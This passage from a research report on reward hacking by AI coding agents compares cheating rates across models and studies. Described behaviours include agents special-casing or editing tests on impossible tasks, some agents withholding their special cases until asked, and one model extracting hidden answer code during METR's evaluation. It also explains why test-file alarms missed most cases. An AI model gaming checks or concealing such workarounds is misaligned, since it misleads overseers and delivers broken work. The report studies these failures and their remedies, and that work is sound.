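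| Ghosh, one-off LiveCodeBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% (5 of 90) | Special-casing |
| Ozer and Nti | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% (0 of 240) | None |
| Ozer and Nti | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% (103 of 120) | Changing the program |
| Ozer and Nti | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% (83 of 120) | Changing the program (18 test edits) |
| Ozer and Nti | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% (78 of 120) | Changing the program (9 test edits) |
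| Ozer and Nti | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% (120 of 120) | Changing the program |
| Ozer and Nti | Kimi K3 | 69% (83 of 120) | Changing the program |

Cheating rates vary widely, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of one set of one-off tasks and none of the 120 it attempted in Ozer and Nti's study. The tasks and prompts differed, so it's hard to say why. One possible reason is that Ozer and Nti's agents submitted a report, where they could point out the faulty test. Zhong and colleagues found that an option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

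### What a watch on the test files would catch

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, agents cheated in 467 episodes and edited the test file in only 27 of them, so an alarm on the test files would have missed the other 440 (94%). In Ghosh's main study and its pilot, the same alarm would have missed all 55 cases of cheating. A language model that judged the agents' final reports caught all 55, because every agent named its special case when asked for a report. Sonnet and Opus, which accounted for 52 of the cases, never mentioned the special case without being asked.

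At least some of the 27 test edits corrected faulty tests. In one task, a test required a count of three words for "hello world". Qwen3.7-Plus correctly reasoned that the test was "objectively wrong" and edited it. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a faulty assertion by reversing it. Both agents broke an explicit instruction. But if the rest of the program was sound, such an edit left both the program and the test correct, whereas special-casing left both wrong.

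The designer can also make the test files read-only. This removes the arrow from D to F, and the path rule then correctly shows that the agent has no incentive on the test files. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, it worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but other models could still special-case the tests.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing. Compared with making them read-only, this removes the information link from the tests to the agent's edits. Without the link, special-casing is very difficult, but the result of the path rule doesn't change: it still allows an incentive on the program and none on the test files. So a diagram that includes the link helps a designer find this remedy, even though the control-incentive rule doesn't. However, the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered problems when they couldn't see the tests.

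### Deciding whether the test or the program is wrong

Biyani and Dvijotham's method finds conflicts between a task's description and its tests, but a conflict doesn't show which of the two is wrong. One language-model agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. A proof checker then tries to confirm that no program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the method proved a conflict in 51.1% of altered SWE-bench tasks. Of the 22 real cases from GitHub, it reported conflicts in nine, eight of them with proofs, and was inconclusive on twelve.

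A proof of this kind is reliable only if the translations are accurate. A reviewer checked 60 of the certificates and judged 52 faithful to the original task. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the description or the test is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the description is right and the tests may be wrong. If the description were wrong instead, changing the test to match it would make the test worse.

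Some tests also check behaviour that the description doesn't cover. Biyani and Dvijotham found this in 51 of their 349 altered tasks. In one, the description concerns stacking matrices, but the altered test requires a wrong answer for matrix multiplication. A program that passes this test multiplies incorrectly but doesn't contradict the description. So a pass on an impossible task doesn't always violate the written specification, though it seems to in most cases.

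Telling an agent which instruction takes priority can greatly reduce cheating. Ozer and Nti repeated their experiment with an added sentence telling the agent that the specification takes priority and to leave a contradictory test failing. None of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes, whereas the five that had cheated originally did so in 88% of the matching episodes. The test was exploratory and used small tasks, so the result may not carry over to harder ones. Zhong and colleagues found that a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but GPT-5 cheated on 54% of conflicting SWE-bench tasks even with a strict prompt.

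The added sentence didn't change what the agents could edit or which programs would pass. An agent whose only goal was to pass the tests would have ignored it. The diagram therefore describes the incentives that a reward for passing creates, but U = M poorly describes what these models were pursuing, at least once the priority was clear. U = M didn't fit Claude Opus 5.5 in Ozer and Nti's original episodes either, since the model never took the only ways to pass.

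### Three time horizons for one model

What counts as cheating can also change an estimate of a model's abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows.

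Some of the cheating gave the model information it wasn't supposed to have. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A diagram based on the designers' intentions would omit the information link from that code to the model's decision.

METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
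|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest depends on detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. The middle figure has a huge range because leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

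METR concluded from other OpenAI benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) The three figures also don't show how many of the tasks the model could have completed honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure or a success means assuming how an honest attempt would have ended, and the run may contain little evidence about that.
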